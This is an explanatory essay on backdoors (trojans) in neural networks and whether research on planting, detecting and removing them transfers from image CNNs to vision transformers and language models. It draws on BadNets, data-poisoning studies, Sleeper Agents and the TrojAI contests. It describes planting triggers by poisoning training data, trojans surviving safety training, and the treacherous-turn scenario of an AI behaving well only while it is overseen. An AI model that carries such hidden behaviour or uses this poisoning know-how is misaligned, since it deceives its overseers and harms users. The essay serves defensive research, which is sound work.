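# Whether research on neural network trojans transfers to new kinds of AI system

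## The question and the background it needs

A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is behaviour that lies dormant in a neural network until a particular trigger appears in the input. On other inputs the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the trojan. Researchers have studied trojans since 2017, at first mostly in small image classifiers, and have developed many ways to plant them, find them and train them out. AI has since moved to other kinds of network, which are far bigger and often work on text, and it is not obvious how much of the older work still helps there. Some advocates of the research care more about harmful behaviour that an advanced AI acquires without anyone planting it, and it is not obvious that the work will help with that either.

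### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it does well on test images the company has never seen. Acting as a dishonest company, they then trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign pictures from the training set, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the original set and the copies together.

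The finished network classified 89.3% of clean images correctly, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It also classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. A careful customer might have noticed that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had slipped from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the overall figure would have passed most acceptance tests. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

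The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target, the output that the trigger produces. Both can be more complex. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a US intelligence research programme on trojans, describes triggers that tint a whole image. It also describes a language model whose target is a habit of answering the user's question properly and then drifting into an advertisement for a fictional product. According to TrojAI's documentation, a good trigger must be rare in normal use, so that the trojan doesn't go off during testing, and should preferably be something the attacker can bring about at will.

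Trojans differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit the mistakes of a network that no one has tampered with. The attacker alters these inputs after the network is trained and can exploit only the weaknesses it already has. To plant a trojan, an attacker tampers with the network beforehand and chooses the weakness.

Two numbers describe an attack of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched inputs that the network gets right. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on trojan defences, defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that set off the trojan. If a tester puts the sticker on 200 stop signs and the network calls 181 of them speed-limit signs, the attack success rate is 90.5%. This rate needs a baseline because the sticker also covers part of the sign, which can cause errors even without a trojan. When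 Gu and colleagues showed stickered signs to a network without a trojan, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A trojaned network that they had trained to give stickered signs a random wrong class was right on only 1.3% of them. The sticker's own effect therefore hardly mattered in their case, but it could with a weaker trojan.

Many detectors assign a suspicion score to a whole network rather than a single image, so they need another measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives four trojaned networks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 16 ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one, the trojaned network has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the ROC-AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

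ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the networks, which becomes important when a detector is used on a new kind of system. Suppose an operator sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. On the eight networks above, the detector catches three of the four trojans and wrongly flags one clean network. Now suppose it scores eight networks of a newer design, and each score is half the corresponding score above. The ranking is the same and ROC-AUC is still 0.81, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the detector flags none of the networks.

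### Filters, patches and words

The traffic-sign network was built around a convolutional network (CNN), which processes an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, recording how strongly each spot matches. The record for one filter is called a channel. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes.

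Gu and colleagues could see which parts of their networks responded to the trigger. In a network for handwritten digits, where the trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, probably because the stickers used as triggers appeared at many sizes and angles. But its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. These results gave defenders reason to hope that a trojan is a small, separate part of a network that they can find and remove.

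A Transformer cuts its input into tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words. In a vision transformer (ViT), they are square patches of the image, so a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in common ViTs. Each block has two steps. The first is attention, in which every token takes in information from the others (in a language model that writes text, only from earlier ones). The network recalculates for each input how much each token takes from each of the others. In the second step, a small ordinary network processes each token separately.

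In a CNN, a sticker's influence spreads outward layer by layer because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas in a ViT the patch with the sticker can affect every other patch in the first block. A defence that searches for one odd channel, or that assumes the trigger's effect stays local for a while, therefore relies on an assumption that doesn't hold in a ViT, though the trojan itself may be just as easy to plant.

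Unknown triggers are also harder to find in text than in images. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so someone looking for a trigger can alter an image slightly, check whether the network's output moves towards some class, and continue in the direction that helps. The gradient gives that direction for all the pixels at once. Words can't be adjusted this way because nothing lies halfway between "mercury" and "thermometer", and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. A search can instead adjust the lists of numbers inside a language model, which do vary smoothly, but it may well end at a point that corresponds to no word.

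The last difference is where networks come from. Gu and colleagues mixed their stickered signs into the main training data. With Transformers, people usually fine-tune, which means they take a network already trained on a great deal of data and train it a bit further on something narrower. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data as the common way to plant a trojan in a Transformer, and adds that the model's normal knowledge and its trojan are then separate from the start. If that is right, it should help defenders, especially those who can compare the model with the clean original.

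Shared models also help the attacker. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that one compromised upstream model could pass its trojan on to many others. Gu and colleagues ran an early test of this in *BadNets*. They took a trojaned US sign network, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The trigger sticker lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 13.3 points (from 74.9% to 61.6%). It lowered the accuracy of a network trained the same way without the trojan by 2.5 points.

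### Where the doubt comes from

For computer security, the question of transfer is a practical one about keeping tools up to date, but it also matters for AI safety. Hendrycks and colleagues grouped trojans with abilities that emerge in a model without its designers' knowledge, under the heading "hidden model functionality". In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored, "played dead" during the check and behaved differently after it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that researchers deliberately implant hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods are sensitive enough to notice a known flaw. They also thought that a contest between people who plant trojans and people who audit models would give the wider search for hidden functions a firm basis.

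In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) connected trojan research to the treacherous turn, a scenario in which an AI behaves well while its overseers can still correct it and turns on them once they can't. A trojaned model also behaves well until a condition is met and then reliably misbehaves, and it has the advantage that researchers can make one in the laboratory today. Woodside and Hendrycks gave the problem their top rating for importance, but they claimed only that trojan research is one way to make initial progress on a problem where an early start matters.

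They also listed criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that trojans might not generalise to real treacherous turns, since "Current Trojans are mostly about flipping predicted classes" and real hidden behaviour might be more complex. Another is that real hidden behaviour "might be hidden very differently from human-created Trojans", in which case trojan detectors might not help. A third, nearly the opposite, is that real hidden behaviour might be easy to predict, for instance because one could read bad intentions directly from the AI's train of thought, in which case trojan detectors would be solving a harder problem than the one that matters.

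None of this is about architecture. Woodside and Hendrycks come closest to discussing it in their entries on other topics, where they remark that vision transformers are harder to visualise than CNNs because they lack channels, and that little knowledge passes between vision and text in research on adversarial examples. Whether a detector works on a new architecture is easy to confuse with whether it works on behaviour that nobody planted. A detector could work as well on language models as on CNNs and still miss unplanted behaviour. It could also work only on CNNs but rest on an idea that applies to both planted and unplanted behaviour.

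Security researchers have themselves raised the doubt about architecture. Most of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were developed for CNNs that classify images. Over 73% had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images with ten classes each. Of the 160 defences they sorted by type of data, 140 worked with one type and 20 with several. Abad and colleagues warn that defences built this way may exploit quirks of one family of networks and so have an "expiration date". According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well for CNNs do significantly worse on vision transformers.

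One argument for trojan research doesn't depend on any detector lasting. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue for starting safety work long before the dangerous systems exist. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimates that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. They also point to the Internet, whose first protocols ignored security and whose users still face the resulting problems. Early research can also expose dead ends, set up benchmarks, and develop ideas that are ready to use in a crisis. This argument seems fair, but it supports early safety research in general. Whether trojan research in particular was a good use of the early years depends on how much of it is still useful.

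### What can transfer, and across what change

Whether trojan research transfers to new kinds of AI system has no single answer, because a line of research has several parts, and some become outdated faster than others. A detector that searches for stickers illustrates this.

| What might transfer | What that means | The sticker-searching detector |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Attackers can still plant trojans in the new kind of system | A language model can carry a secret phrase that changes its answers |
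| The principle | The fact about trojaned systems that the detector relies on still holds | One small addition pushes almost any input to the target |
| The method | The concrete procedure still works, perhaps after adaptation | Adjust a patch of pixels until the predicted class flips, and note how small the patch can be |
| The finished detector | The same program, with the same settings and alarm threshold, still works | Code that its makers tuned on CNNs gives correct verdicts on ViTs |

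Success in a lower row of the table usually implies success in the rows above it. If a finished detector works unchanged on a new kind of system, then the method works there and the principle presumably holds, although the detector may instead have picked up some quirk in how the testers built their trojaned models. Failure in a lower row doesn't imply failure in the rows above. In the halved-scores example, the finished detector failed completely, but a new threshold would have repaired it. Evidence that the threat transfers is also not evidence that the defences do, since trojans could work on a new kind of system even if every method of finding them fails there.

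Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked in one domain, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language processing. The teams could keep the overarching technique roughly the same, but moving it to a new domain took significant work. In the table's terms, the principle transferred, the method transferred only after that work, and the finished detector often did not transfer.

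The systems themselves can change in five distinct ways: in architecture, as from CNN to Transformer; in type of data, as from images to text; in size; in training method; and by replacing deep learning with something else. In practice, several of these change at once. A language model differs from the traffic-sign network of 2017 in architecture, data, size and training, so when a detector fails on it, that failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Comparing a CNN with a ViT on the same pictures is closer to a clean test of architecture, but experimenters often train the CNN from scratch and fine-tune the ViT from a pretrained model, which may explain part of any gap between them. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that they knew of no effect of more accurate models on trojan attacks or defences, though there was limited evidence because most of the field worked on image models.

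Each piece of evidence therefore applies only to one level of the table and to the changes its experimenters made. A result for a finished detector on a ViT does not establish whether the underlying principle transfers. Likewise, a method that still works on a small text classifier has not yet been shown to work on a model a thousand times larger.

No experiment can test whether trojan research transfers to a successor to deep learning, because no successor exists yet. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a discouraging precedent: safety methods from electromechanical hardware did not generalise to the new problems of software, and they expected software methods to fail similarly on machine learning. Researchers can only ask which properties of a system each trojan method depends on, such as readable weights or output that varies smoothly with input, and how likely a successor is to share them.

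## Planting trojans and training them out

An attacker who poisons training data needs to know very little about the network that will be trained on it. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the process many thousands of times.

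Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, write the loss on a poisoned training set as a sum of two parts:

loss = (errors on clean examples, against the correct labels) + (errors on poisoned examples, against the attacker's target)

Gradient descent treats clean and poisoned images alike. The usual measure of error on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. If an image of a stop sign with a sticker has the false label "speed limit", a network that ignores the sticker might give that label a probability of 1%, for an error of about 4.6. A network that has connected the sticker with "speed limit" might give it 99%, for an error of about 0.01. Learning the connection lowers the loss, just as learning that stop signs are red does. It also barely raises the loss on clean images, since they have no sticker.

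The formula has no term for filters, patches or words, so the attack should work on any network that gradient descent can fit, as long as the network can detect the trigger and there are enough poisoned examples to have an effect. The *BadNets* experiments of 2017 showed that small CNNs meet both conditions. Other architectures could make either condition harder to meet.

### CNNs against vision transformers

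Yuan and colleagues compared two ResNets, which are CNNs, with two DeiTs, which are vision transformers that need less training data than the original design. All four had already learned to classify ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers added a trigger to a tenth of the training images, relabeled those images as the target class, and trained each network for one more pass through the data.

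A white square trigger that exactly filled one of the DeiTs' 16-by-16-pixel patches had an attack success rate of 96.3% on both DeiTs, and 91.5% and 94.1% on the ResNets. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point or less on the DeiTs and by up to three on the ResNets. When Yuan and colleagues moved the square to straddle four patches, the success rates dropped to 91.1% and 94.0% on the DeiTs but rose slightly on the ResNets. This fits their explanation that a trigger filling a whole patch can draw the network's attention to that patch.

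The DeiTs were slightly easier to trojan than the ResNets when the trigger was a well-placed square, but much harder when it was a very faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image. With the picture blended into the poisoned training images at a strength of 2%, the attack worked about 95% of the time on the ResNets and only about 21% of the time on the DeiTs. Doubling the strength to 4% removed most of this difference, and the attack then worked over 99% of the time on the ResNets and 91% to 95% of the time on the DeiTs.

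Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, compared seven architectures on ImageNet using three kinds of attack. The *BadNets* method uses visible patches and false labels. The hidden-trigger attack uses poisoned images that look normal and have correct labels. WaNet uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. For each attack, they poisoned 600 images, or 0.05% of the dataset, and averaged the results over ten pairs of source and target classes.

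| Architecture | Visible patch | Hidden trigger | Warping | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Base (vision transformer) | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| PatchConv (convolutions, then attention) | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
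| ResMLP (patches, no attention) | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that ViT is the least robust architecture, though CaiT is slightly worse by their own averages. They suspect that attention is the cause, because it lets a patch containing the trigger dominate the others. In ResMLP, how much each patch takes from the others is fixed after training. To test this explanation, they replaced the attention layers of a small ViT with ResMLP's layers, changed nothing else, and trained both versions from scratch. The average attack success rate fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%.

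That experiment is the best evidence that attention itself makes a difference, because it holds the rest of the architecture constant. The table is weaker evidence, partly because PatchConv also uses attention and did no worse than the CNNs. In addition, Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network, so the attacks could use only features the network had already learned from clean images. An architecture's score may therefore depend on its earlier training as much as on its design.

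In both studies, visible patches worked somewhat better on vision transformers. The results differed for triggers that cover the whole image. Yuan and colleagues found the transformers much more resistant to the faintest picture, while Subramanya and colleagues found that warping images worked better on ViT-Base than on any CNN they tested. The studies used different triggers and training, so neither result refutes the other, but it would be unwise to rank the architectures on this evidence. The ranking also matters little for whether the threat transfers, since both groups trojaned every architecture they tried. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, likewise found ViTs "quite vulnerable to existing attacks".

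The studies also differ sharply on how much data an attacker must poison. On the smaller DeiT, the white square of Yuan and colleagues worked 94.2% of the time when they poisoned 2% of the images, but only 0.02% of the time when they poisoned 1%, or about 12,000 images. Subramanya and colleagues poisoned only 600 images, and their visible patch worked 69.6% of the time on ViT-Base. The most likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues trained for one pass, with a learning rate a hundred times lower, whereas Subramanya and colleagues trained for ten. The trigger also matters. When Yuan and colleagues optimised the contents of the square to attract attention (a version they call BadViT), it worked 95% of the time with only 0.2% of the images poisoned. The percentage of poisoned data is evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed.

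### Language models

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, a lot of text to insert into someone else's dataset. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because they train on more data.

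Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes had additional runs with half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

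The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

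Over 20 times as much clean text didn't dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which works against dilution. The rarity of the trigger phrase in clean text presumably helps the attacker too, because little of that text contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on and hardly at all on their share of the data. They also tested a later stage of training by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they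 needed. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface gave the same result.

The threat has thus persisted despite a new architecture, a move from images to text, and a large increase in model size. However, the largest model in these experiments is small by commercial standards, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times larger. The target behaviors were also simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as making an AI agent take harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more poisoned documents.

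The researchers also did not test whether a trojan planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive, although Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that trojans planted after pretraining could survive safety training. When the researchers continued training the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the trojans slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but not in a simple way. One trojan faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

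### Repair by further training

The simplest way to try to train out a trojan is to fine-tune the network on clean examples with correct labels. This requires only a trainable network and some trustworthy data, so it can be used with any architecture. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so a network with a trojan can have exactly the same loss on them as a network without one. Gradient descent therefore doesn't directly remove the trojan, which fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

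Some methods make fine-tuning more effective at removing trojans. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can add it to training examples while keeping their correct labels, which trains the network to ignore it. Reese and colleagues describe SEAM, a method from the TrojAI programme that doesn't require the trigger. It first fine-tunes the network on clean data with random labels, which makes the network forget both its proper task and the trojan. A second round of fine-tuning on a small, correctly labelled set then restores the proper task.

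Pruning removes neurons that appear to be involved in the trojan, such as those that a reconstructed trigger activates. Fine-pruning follows this with fine-tuning, which repairs some of the damage pruning does to the network's normal performance. Unlike fine-tuning alone, pruning works only if the trojan is in neurons the network doesn't otherwise need, as seemed to be the case in the 2017 traffic-sign network.

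Distillation trains a second network, the student, to copy the first on clean inputs. If no input contains the trigger, the student gets no examples of the trojan to copy. One version that Reese and colleagues describe uses a "teacher" to guide the fine-tuning of the suspect network, and needs only 5% of the clean training data. Reese called distilling a larger model into a smaller one "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers", according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. He claimed only that it removes some triggers, and training a capable student could be expensive for a large language model.

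Yuan and colleagues tested fine-pruning on a DeiT backdoored with their BadViT trigger. The attack success rate stayed above 85% until they had pruned 90% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, by which point accuracy on clean images had dropped sharply. Fine-tuning afterwards didn't make the method work. Because they designed the trigger to exploit attention, this apparent failure to transfer from CNNs may be due as much to the strength of the attack as to the architecture.

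They also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches each class for a small trigger that would send other images there, and suspects a class whose trigger is abnormally small. With a plainer trigger, it found the trojan and the right target class in both a DeiT and a ResNet, though the anomaly score was lower for the DeiT (2.74 against 4.63). With BadViT it still raised an alarm but named the wrong class. A defender who used that answer to fine-tune the network would be training it to ignore the wrong trigger. (Yuan and colleagues report that PatchDrop, a filter Doan and colleagues built for ViTs, did no better: it caught 99.6% of triggered images but flagged almost as many clean ones.)

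Developers of newer repair methods have tried to make them less dependent on architecture. Reese and colleagues say two TrojAI methods, MergeGuard and ETF-FT, work on both CNNs and Transformers. MergeGuard simplifies and merges a network's fully connected layers, while ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical one and fine-tunes the rest.

### What TrojAI's two repair contests found

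A repair can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by ruining the network. TrojAI combined both in one score:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair lowers a trojan's attack success rate from 0.90 to 0.18 and the network's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.76. The attack success rate has fallen by 80% (0.72/0.90), and the network has kept 95% of its accuracy (0.76/0.80). Fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

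The contests also included clean networks, because a defender often won't know which networks have a trojan. For these, TrojAI set the first factor to 1, so the score was the share of accuracy that remained. A repair that does nothing therefore scores 0 on every trojaned network and 1 on every clean one, which averages 0.50 if half the networks are clean.

In the image contest of June 2024, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. It left an attack success rate of 0.24 and cut accuracy to 0.71 on the trojaned networks and 0.51 on the clean ones. These figures are consistent with a contest that had equal numbers of trojaned and clean networks. If so, pruning was barely better than doing nothing.

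PSMA, a method from the research institute SRI, did far better. SRI trained a separate network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, to examine another network's internal activity as it processes each image. A version that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79. A version that corrects the activity scored 0.94 in Reese and colleagues' text and 0.97 in their table; the component figures fit 0.94. But PSMA runs alongside the suspect network without changing its weights, so anyone who runs the network without PSMA still has the trojan.

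The language model contest, run by the US standards institute NIST, followed in October 2024. Its documentation, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, describes 21 hidden test models based on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, both open models. The trojans had attack success rates of roughly 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 before repair, and entrants had one hour of computing time per model. The organisers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, instead of classification accuracy.

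The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce had a Fidelity of 0.52, and the organisers' example code had 0.45. The leaderboard's MMLU averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans and 9 were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. If the best entry scored close to 1 on the clean models, it averaged only about 0.16, or slightly more, on the trojaned ones. Attacks on the trojaned models still succeeded at an average rate of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the example code. Another entry reduced that rate to 0.41, but its MMLU score was 0.25, the same as random guessing on a four-option exam. Its Fidelity was 0.30, well below the 0.43 for leaving the models unchanged.

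The gap between 0.94 for images and 0.52 for language doesn't establish that language models are much harder to repair. The high image scores came from a guard that SRI had trained on hundreds of example networks. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 288 training networks for the image contest, whereas entrants in the language contest got two, one clean and one trojaned. The contests also differed in architecture, type of target, measure of accuracy and share of clean models. Pruning, which does alter the weights, beat doing nothing by about 0.02 on images, while the best language entry beat doing nothing by about 0.09. On that comparison, language models don't look harder to repair, although it also compares different methods.

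The contests do show that general repairs requiring few resources did poorly in both settings. Reese and colleagues call removing trojans completely an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is free of them.

SRI's Tele-LoRA is one modest sign that a repair method can transfer between language models. It uses a small network to predict a correction to a language model's weights from the model's activity on harmless sentences. After learning from Llama 3.1 8B, and without any examples from the other two models, it reduced jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which have different sizes and numbers of layers. However, jailbreaks aren't trojans, and SRI assumed that a defender would already have access to repaired or trojaned models to learn from.

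## Detectors that read the weights

Training a trojan into a network changes its weights, so a defender might be able to detect the trojan from the weights alone. The defender then doesn't have to know the trigger, guess the target or run a suspect program. The approach also looks easy to transfer, because weights are lists of numbers whether the network handles pictures, text or malware.

### From a pile of networks to a suspicion score

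The defender collects clean and trojaned networks that share one architecture and labels each of them. The defender then computes a list of numerical features for each network and trains a classifier to predict the label from them. To check a new network, the defender computes the same features, and the classifier estimates the probability that the network has a trojan.

The features can be simple. One TrojAI team, ICSI, used the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights in each layer, along with norms (measures of their overall size) and singular values. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. A trojan that makes a layer respond strongly to one pattern might enlarge one of these singular values.

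*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a classifier given the norm of each layer's weights judged 64% of new networks correctly in tests on TrojAI's image classifiers. The average norm was no better than guessing, so the classifier was not simply detecting larger weights overall, which one might expect in a trojaned network because a small trigger has to have a large effect. Detectors of this kind typically use whatever differences they find between trojaned and clean networks. Often nobody can explain those differences, which makes it hard to predict where a detector will stop working.

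Huster and colleagues went further and used the weights themselves as features, a method known as linear weight analysis. If θ₁ to θₙ are the selected weights of a network, the detector calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₙθₙ + b))

where p is the estimated probability of a trojan. A weighted sum (including b) of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Logistic regression chooses the coefficients a₁ to aₙ and the constant b to minimise the average error on the labelled networks, counting −ln p for a trojaned network and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

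Such a classifier could easily fit coincidences, because each network has millions of weights and there are perhaps a hundred example networks. The method therefore picks the 25 arrays of weights that best separate trojaned from clean networks, and then the 1,000 most discriminating weights within those arrays. It also puts the weights on a common scale. If all the networks descend from one pretrained model, it subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning.

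### The order of the neurons

Linear weight analysis assumes that a given position in the list means the same thing in every network. A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how this can fail. Let its output be

f(x) = 2·ReLU(5x) + 3·ReLU(x)

where ReLU, a very common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The incoming weights are (5, 1), the outgoing weights are (2, 3), and f(1) = 10 + 3 = 13. Now swap the two neurons, so that the incoming weights are (1, 5) and the outgoing weights (3, 2). The output is the same for every x, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But a detector that relies on the first incoming weight gets a 5 from one network and a 1 from the other, and may call one trojaned and the other clean. Training from random weights is as likely to produce one order as the other, and a layer of 512 neurons has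 512! possible orders.

Huster and colleagues address this by sorting each array of weights. Both networks then have incoming weights (1, 5) and outgoing weights (2, 3), and the first position always holds the smallest weight. But sorting loses information. A third network that has incoming weights (1, 5) and outgoing weights (2, 3) before sorting computes a different function, with f(1) = 2 + 15 = 17, but its sorted weights are identical to those of the other two.

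Networks that people fine-tune from the same pretrained model should mostly keep their neurons in the same places. Sorting them would then lose information for little gain. Huster and colleagues' results, which Reese and colleagues reproduce, largely fit this explanation:

| Networks | Starting weights | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
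| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT, German traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet (a CNN), street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ViT, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Vision transformers (ViTs) appear in both halves of the table, and sorting helped greatly in one half and hurt in the other. Results for the small CNN were similar to those for the ViTs trained from random weights, while results for the fine-tuned ResNets were similar to those for the fine-tuned ViTs. This suggests that the initial weights mattered more than the architecture.

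Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks from random weights on pictures of clothing, using both a CNN and a network without convolutions. Detection was poor for both designs when the weights were unsorted, but with sorting, 20 example networks were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on either.

A shared starting point helps the detector but isn't always necessary. The CIFAR-100 networks in the table had random starting weights, yet the detector separated them perfectly without sorting. It also scored 1.00 and 0.89 without sorting in two TrojAI rounds on game-playing and navigation agents, which had random starting weights too. One possible explanation is that some trojans shift most of the weights in an array in the same direction, which is detectable whatever the order of the neurons.

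The harm from sorting is also less certain than the benefit. On TrojAI's test server, the detector scored 0.99 on the street-scene round both with and without sorting, although the table shows drops of up to 0.20 for the same round. Reese and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. In a round on fine-tuned question-answering models, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

The label "random" also needs qualifying, because the trojaned networks in the top half didn't themselves start from random weights. The networks in that half come from a 2022 contest that Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. The organisers made each trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one, with penalties that kept it similar to clean networks. Even so, the trojaned networks apparently had no single ancestor in common. The two halves of the table also differ in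 their images and attacks, so the comparison of ViTs with ViTs is only suggestive.

SRI tried a more principled remedy than sorting by building a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, against 0.67 for one that read only summaries of them. But the method didn't scale, since analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models, needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

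### Success on many tasks, and one clear failure

TrojAI tested weight analysis on a wide range of tasks. Reese and colleagues give these ROC-AUC scores for linear weight analysis without sorting, the best competing entry of any kind, and ICSI's weight statistics:

| Round and task | Linear weight analysis | Best other entry | ICSI's statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
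| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 12, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | – | – | 0.72 |

Most of these scores are high, and the method worked on images, text and game-playing with little change. This is good evidence that the method transfers. But the teams trained a new classifier on new labelled networks each time, so the scores don't show whether a finished detector would transfer too. Linear weight analysis even needs a separate classifier for each architecture within a round.

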